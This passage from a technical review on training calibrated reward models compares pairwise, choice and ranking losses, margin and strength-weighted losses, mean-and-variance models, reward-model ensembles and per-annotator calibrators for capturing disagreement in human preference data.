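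Discarding the offsets can also lose useful information. If a language model usually writes long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, comparisons within prompts provide little information about the value of length, but comparing average ratings across prompts can reveal it. Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for linear models that reflect this tradeoff. The bound for fitting ratings includes a term for the part of the offsets that the linear model can't represent. The bound for fitting differences has no such term, but it includes one that grows when responses to the same prompt seldom differ in a relevant feature.

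They simulated this tradeoff with 200 prompts and eight responses each. In one setting, only 2 percent of responses differed from the prompt's usual type in the feature that determined their value, so all eight responses to a prompt were of the same type about 85 percent of the time. They measured regret, the reward a developer loses by selecting the model's highest-scoring response instead of the best one. Without prompt offsets, fitting ratings gave 0.004 less regret than fitting differences. With offsets of 0.5 in the simulation's units, fitting differences gave 0.019 less regret, and with offsets of 2 it gave 0.25 less.

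Lee and colleagues then trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its own responses. They trained on 800 prompts, tested on 200, and took the ratings from three existing reward models. Fitting differences gave clearly lower regret for all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512 responses per prompt, regret was 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 percent lower, depending on the reward model. Human preference datasets usually have between two and nine responses per prompt, far fewer than the 64 at which the advantage became consistent.

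In a smaller test, they used the pairwise log loss to guide a search for solutions to mathematics problems. Models trained on preferences solved 16 and 13 of 100 problems, compared with 15 and 10 for models trained on ratings. Each result comes from one search run, and the differences of one and three problems could easily be due to chance. None of these experiments measured calibration or used divided human votes. The experiments support the Poolwise finding that prompt offsets can contain useful information but, like Poolwise, they can't separate the pairwise loss from the choice loss.

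### The missing experiment

No comparison has yet trained models with the pairwise and choice losses on the same rankings from many people, then scored their predicted probabilities on held-out votes. Such a comparison could start with PRISM, an existing dataset in which any screen with three or more differently rated chatbot answers supplies both pair votes and a first choice. Each screen has only one person's ratings, but comparing two models requires only one vote per item. A team could divide the people into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. With four training methods (all pairs, the winner against each loser, the choice loss and the full-ranking loss), this would take 20 training runs.

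PRISM has some weaknesses for this purpose. People wrote their own prompts, which may reveal something about their tastes, and the ratings can be inconsistent. It also contains no deliberately written near copies, for which the theory predicts that the losses differ most.

The votes behind one of Yang and colleagues' video benchmarks could provide a larger test of pair shares. For that benchmark, 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons between answers from 19 models to 497 questions, or roughly 1.1 votes for each possible pair. The researchers then removed cycles from the combined preferences to get consistent rankings, which eliminated 22 percent of the links between answers. This is reasonable for an accuracy benchmark, but it also removes evidence of disagreement that log loss on the original votes would use. The votes contain no first choices, so they can't provide both halves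 of a crossed test.

A new dataset could deliberately include near copies. Annotators would rank three responses to each prompt. For half of the prompts, two responses would be paraphrases of each other and the third would take a different approach, such as a much shorter answer. For the other half, all three would differ.

In the 60–40 example, with one ranking per test prompt, detecting the advantage of the choice loss on first choices takes roughly 340 prompts with near copies, compared with the 260 calculated earlier for the advantage of all pairs on pair shares. Both numbers quadruple if the models' predictions differ by only half as much as in the example.

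The number of annotators also matters, because several rankings from one person may give little more information than one. A reasonable test would have 340 annotators, each ranking two prompts with near copies and two without, or 1,360 rankings in all. Even if each person's tastes never varied across prompts, 340 people would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the example.

About 5,000 other prompts with one ranking each might be enough to train a small model, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a similar number in their Poolwise experiments. Different annotators should supply these rankings. At two minutes per ranking, annotating the training and test data would take about 210 hours. The team should tune the learning rate separately for each loss, repeat each run with several random seeds, and report results before and after refitting the temperature on a few hundred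 rankings held out from training.

On prompts with near copies, all-pairs training should do best on pair shares and the choice loss on first-choice shares, as in the 60–40 example. If the choice loss does worse on pairs, the cause could be the votes it leaves out or the way it trains the network. The model trained on the winner against each loser leaves out the same votes, so comparing the two would help show which it is.

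## Can a model that represents disagreement be better calibrated than a single score?

All the training methods in the proposed experiment give each response one score, and some errors come from using a single score rather than from the loss. In the 60–40 example, no score gap between the long and short answers matches both the pair shares and the first-choice shares. A model with more than one number per response might match both, and might also show which responses people disagree about.

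### What a single score leaves out

Suppose annotators split evenly between two dull answers because they hardly care which they get. They also split evenly between two answers to a political question, but here half love the first answer and hate the second, and the other half feel the reverse. A reward model that gives equal scores within each pair correctly predicts a 50 percent split for both. But if a developer sends users one of the two answers at random, nobody minds in the first case and half of them are unhappy in the second.

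*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes a 50 percent label to mean that the two answers are equally good. It modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so that a pair's influence shrinks to zero as its label approaches 50 percent. This is harmless for the dull pair, but it also discards the political pair. The method also gives up calibration, because for any label above 50 percent its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a model that matches the labels exactly may produce a low-reward answer most often.

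A single score leaves out how much annotators disagree, which causes errors in the predicted choice shares once a third response enters the comparison. Suppose annotators' opinions of each response are normally distributed and independent across responses. Opinions of a dull answer have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, those of a divisive answer have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and those of a good answer have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

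| Pair | True pair share | Best single-score prediction |
|---|---|---|
| good over dull | 92% | 83% |
| good over divisive | 69% | 78% |
| divisive over dull | 50% | 59% |

To match the tie between the dull and divisive answers, a single-score model has to score them equally, but it then wrongly predicts that the good answer beats both equally often. The best compromise is wrong by 9 points on every pair.

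### Margins and preference strength

One early remedy keeps the single score but asks for larger gaps where people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m from the gap in the pairwise loss:

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^−(s_winner − s_loser − m)) ]

The margin is 1 if the votes on a pair are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. The ten votes per pair came from the language model Llama-3 70B Instruct because collecting enough human votes would have been expensive.

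Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and their estimates were averaged. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several correct answers, the average absolute gap between predictions and estimates fell from 0.263 to 0.234, and the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44 pairs, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The estimates are guesses about how a population would vote rather than actual votes. The training votes have a similar weakness, because ten samples from one language model show how unsure that model is, which may not resemble how people divide. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for such synthetic votes is mixed.

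The margin also changes the probabilities the model learns. Suppose the training labels are individual votes, the margins reflect the true shares, and the model can fit every pair. The model then predicts 61 percent when the true share is 60 percent, 74 when it is 70, and 95 when it is 90. The improvement in the test may have come from the information about which pairs are contested, which a single vote lacks.

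Other records can indicate the strength of a preference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use the time an annotator took, the strength the annotator stated, or the agreement among several annotators. They sort comparisons from strongest to weakest within groups where the signal is comparable, such as one annotator's answers. For two comparisons, where g₁ is the winner's lead in the stronger one and g₂ the lead in the weaker one, the loss is

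−ln [ e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) ] − ln [ e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1) ]

This is the full-ranking loss with score gaps in place of scores. The 1 comes from an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, which pushes each winner's score above its loser's. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary pairwise loss, so a developer can mix in pairs that have no strength signal.

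On MultiPref, ranking comparisons by annotator agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training, averaged over 30 repetitions. Ranking by agreement also matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.414). Ranking by response time did poorly, but annotators also filled in justifications and ratings for each comparison, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

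None of these results measures calibration. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a correlation between true and predicted gap sizes for simulated data with known scores, but multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the correlation, so it can't detect overconfidence. The new loss can also shift the scale. If two comparisons are equally strong, each with a true share of 80 percent, and a coin toss decides their order, the loss is lowest at a gap that corresponds to 71 percent. A developer who wants probabilities should therefore refit the temperature.

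Agreement, the signal that worked best, can't distinguish the dull pair from the political one, because annotators split evenly on both. Response times and stated preference strength could in principle, since people may hesitate over the dull answers but choose quickly, in opposite directions, between the political ones. But ResponseRank combines these signals into one score per response, so strong preferences for opposite sides cancel out.

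### A mean and a variance for each response

The bell curves in the first example suggest a direct remedy, which is to have the reward model predict both the mean and the spread of opinion. Fang and colleagues study such a model. With means r and standard deviations s, it predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

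Pairwise votes don't determine the means and standard deviations. As with single scores, the predictions don't change if you add a constant to every mean. They also don't change if you multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive constant. Both constants can differ between prompts, so pairwise votes can't show that one prompt divides people more than another. For the dull and political pairs, the means are equal, so the prediction is 50 percent for any spread.

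These changes don't affect calibration, but small candidate sets leave another ambiguity that does. In the 60–40 example, the model can reproduce all three pair shares by representing people as disagreeing mainly about the short answer B or mainly about the long answers A1 and A2. It predicts the correct 40 percent of first choices for B if nearly all the disagreement is about B, but only 16 percent if nearly all of it is about the long answers.

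Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds. For each response, annotators could say whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Place these thresholds at −1 and 1. For the dull answer in the first example, 98 percent of people would call it acceptable and 2 percent would call it good. For the divisive answer, the figures would be 69 and 31 percent. Each percentage corresponds to a number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold, z₁ for the lower threshold and z₂ for the upper one, so

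s = (upper threshold − lower threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

For the dull answer this gives 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, and for the divisive one 2 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. The mean then follows from either threshold. The researchers prove that two anchors are enough to determine both quantities. They also give an error bound with separate terms for the numbers of comparisons and anchor labels, so many comparisons can't make up for too few anchor labels.

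Knowing the spread still doesn't show who agrees with whom. In the 60–40 example, if the people who like the long answers dislike B and the others feel the reverse, anchors would show roughly equal spreads for all three responses. The model treats opinions of different responses as independent, so it would predict that B gets about 24 percent of first choices. The true share is 40 percent because the same people like both A1 and A2.

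In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from model scores, not from people. They scored each response with an existing reward model or a language model as judge, and placed the thresholds at two quantiles of those scores. One score decides both labels for a response, so neither label reflects disagreement among people. A model that predicted the labels perfectly would need a spread near zero for every response between the thresholds. The table gives Brier scores for models based on Llama-3.2-3B, with anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

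| Model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench / PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench / PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| one score, soft labels | 0.209 / 0.236 | 0.169 / 0.267 |
| mean and variance | 0.201 / 0.242 | 0.168 / 0.264 |
| mean and variance, with anchors | 0.167 / 0.239 | 0.141 / 0.246 |

Adding a variance alone made little difference. With anchors, the Brier score improved clearly on RewardBench, where each pair has a designated winner. On PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences, it improved after training on HelpSteer3 but not after training on MultiPref. The improvements may come from the quality information in the judge's labels, which the single-score models didn't receive, rather than from the variance. Training a single-score model on the same labels would distinguish between these explanations.

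In best-of-n selection, responses chosen by a low quantile of predicted opinion, which penalises spread, scored better on a separate reward model than responses chosen by higher quantiles. If the spread did measure human disagreement, selecting by a low quantile would favour bland answers over divisive ones.

A model can predict a whole distribution without representing disagreement. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, train a "distributional" reward model for generated videos, each rated by four annotators. They first train a scorer on the videos where the annotators nearly agreed, then replace the ratings of the remaining videos with its predictions. The reward model's target for each video is a single point, so the best-fitting distribution has no spread.

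### Ensembles of reward models

Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble of reward models. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, and the weighted fraction of votes is the predicted pair share. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if its average share error is at most ε. Only the order of each model's scores matters, not their scale, so the ensemble's confidence comes from the weights.

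An ensemble can fit pair shares that no single score can. In a Condorcet cycle where two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a single score is wrong by 17 points on every pair. An ensemble of three equally weighted members, which rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, reproduces all three shares exactly.

An ensemble with one member per annotator would be perfect but too large to use. Far fewer members are enough for a small error. In an ensemble of k members, each can reproduce the preferences of one annotator drawn at random. On a pair with true share p, the fraction of members that rank the first response higher has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error in the share is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one draw must do as well as the average, so about 1/(4ε) members are enough for a squared error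 of ε. For ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 points, that is 25 members. With eight members the bound is 0.031, or about 18 points, although the error will be smaller where people mostly agree.

The theorem shows that a good ensemble exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exact pair shares for all its responses. No known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of responses grows. The proof shows that a fast method could also decide whether a table of pair shares could come from some population of rankings, a problem already known to be hard. This is no obstacle for the small candidate sets in preference data. Four responses have only 24 rankings, and a standard linear program can find suitable weights for them. In practice, it is harder to train ensemble members whose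 votes carry over to new prompts.

A calibrated ensemble might contain a member with views that almost nobody holds. Developers can remove such outliers, but doing so quickly weakens the calibration guarantee. If the removed members have a quarter of the total weight, an error of 0.01 can rise to as much as 0.12.

### Training the members one at a time

Since an exact search is impractical, Halpern and colleagues train the members in stages. They fit the first member to the observed vote shares by minimizing the squared error of its Bradley-Terry probabilities. They fit each later member to the residuals, which are the observed shares minus the ensemble's current predictions. After each stage, they refit all the weights.

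In an example with two pairs, annotators prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and C to D by 90 to 10.

| Stage | Newest member votes for | Weights | Predictions for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | 1 | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | B and D | 0.75, 0.25 | 75%, 75% |
| 3 | B and C | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 60%, 90% |

After the first stage, the ensemble overstates support for both A and C, so the second member learns to vote against both. These two members always give A and C the same share of the vote, and the best weights leave an error of 15 points on each pair. The residuals now have opposite signs, so the third member votes for B on the first pair and C on the second, which makes the fit exact.

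The researchers trained eight ensemble members on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Three of the datasets contain human votes, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, uses ten reward models as annotators. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four members had a lower squared error than the best possible single deterministic reward, and the improvement tapered off at around six members. The paper plots these errors but doesn't give their numerical values.

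The deterministic baseline always votes for the majority's choice, so it predicts 100 percent for every winner. It is a hard ranking, not a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities, and its squared error on a 60–40 pair is 0.4² = 0.16. Predicting 50 percent would give an error of only 0.01. If the majority's share on a pair is p, the difference between the two errors is

(1 − p)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.75 − p

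The average majority share is 63 percent in MultiPref, 74 percent in HelpSteer2, 76 percent in PersonalLLM and 84 percent in Reddit TL;DR. If the held-out pairs have similar averages, a model that predicts 50 percent for every pair would beat the baseline by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, but lose to it by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. Beating the baseline therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is better calibrated than an ordinary reward model.

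(The baseline is generous in another way. It takes the majority from the test votes themselves, so it always picks the winning side even when only three or four people voted.)

The missing comparison, between an ensemble and a well-trained single score, would need no extra training. The first member of each ensemble is a single reward model trained on soft labels, and its Bradley-Terry probabilities could be scored on the same held-out votes. Until someone does this, only theory supports the ensembles' advantage, and its size depends on how far real pair shares depart from what a single scale can produce.

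An ensemble that matches every pair share can still get the first-choice shares wrong. In the 60–40 example, an ensemble could give 40 percent weight to each of the rankings A1 > B > A2 and A2 > B > A1, and 10 percent to each of A1 > A2 > B and A2 > A1 > B. It would match every pair share, but none of its members would rank B first, even though 40 percent of annotators do. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer would need rankings or choices from larger sets to avoid this. An ensemble trained on those could match both kinds of share, since it can contain the annotators' actual rankings.

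Halpern and colleagues suggest using the disagreement within an ensemble by training a language model on each member's rewards. A developer could then show users several answers, choose the language model that fits a user's stated preferences, or sample among the models according to the ensemble's weights.

### Calibrators for individual annotators

If a dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can keep one score per response and fit a separate calibrator to each annotator. The simplest calibrator is a multiplier on the score gap between two responses. An annotator with a multiplier of 2 picks the higher-scored response more often than one with a multiplier of 0.5.

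Most annotators don't cast enough votes to determine their multiplier precisely, so the developer moves each estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The weight on an annotator's own estimate is

(spread of true multipliers)² / [ (spread of true multipliers)² + (standard error of the estimate)² ]

and the rest goes to the average. Suppose the multipliers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the score gaps are all 1. An annotator with four votes then gets a weight of 16 percent on their own estimate, and one with 20 votes gets 50 percent. MultiPref's 227 crowdworkers cast about 166 votes each on average, which would give a weight of 89 percent.

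To predict a pair share, the developer should average the probabilities over the estimated distribution of true multipliers. Averaging over the shrunken estimates would make the population look too uniform, because those estimates vary less than the true multipliers. At a weight of 50 percent, for example, they have only half the variance.

A multiplier can't represent the political pair, because any multiple of a zero gap is still zero, so the calibrator would predict that every annotator chooses at random. It needs a term for a feature that annotators value differently, such as length. In the 60–40 example, a strong positive weight on length for 60 percent of annotators and a strong negative weight for the rest would reproduce both the pair shares and the first-choice shares. But the developer has to know which features matter or learn them from the votes. If each person casts few votes,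 shrinkage also pulls the minority's weights towards the majority's.

### Requirements when votes are few

These methods need different kinds of data, and two votes per item can be enough for some of them but not for others.

| Method | Several votes per item | Annotator identities | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| disagreement margin | yes, human or synthetic | no | none |
| ResponseRank with agreement | yes | no | none |
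| ResponseRank with time or stated strength | no | yes, to compare answers within one person | a record of the signal |
| mean and variance | no | no | human ratings against two thresholds |
| ensemble | no, in principle | no | one training run per member |
| annotator calibrators | no | yes | many votes per annotator |

Small samples distort margins most, because chance agreement counts as real agreement. On a 60–40 pair the margin should be 0.2, but it averages 0.40 if the developer computes it from four votes and 0.52 from two. ResponseRank has a similar problem when it uses annotator agreement.

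Ensembles avoid this bias because their squared-error loss has the same optimum with single votes as with exact vote shares. However, Halpern and colleagues trained only on pairs with several votes. With single votes, a large network may memorise individual choices, and later members would then learn from residuals that are mostly noise. A developer could stop adding members when the error on held-out votes stops falling.

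Human anchor labels could also come from one person per response, as long as the model averages over similar responses. But a small pool of raters with similar tastes would make a divisive answer look uncontroversial.
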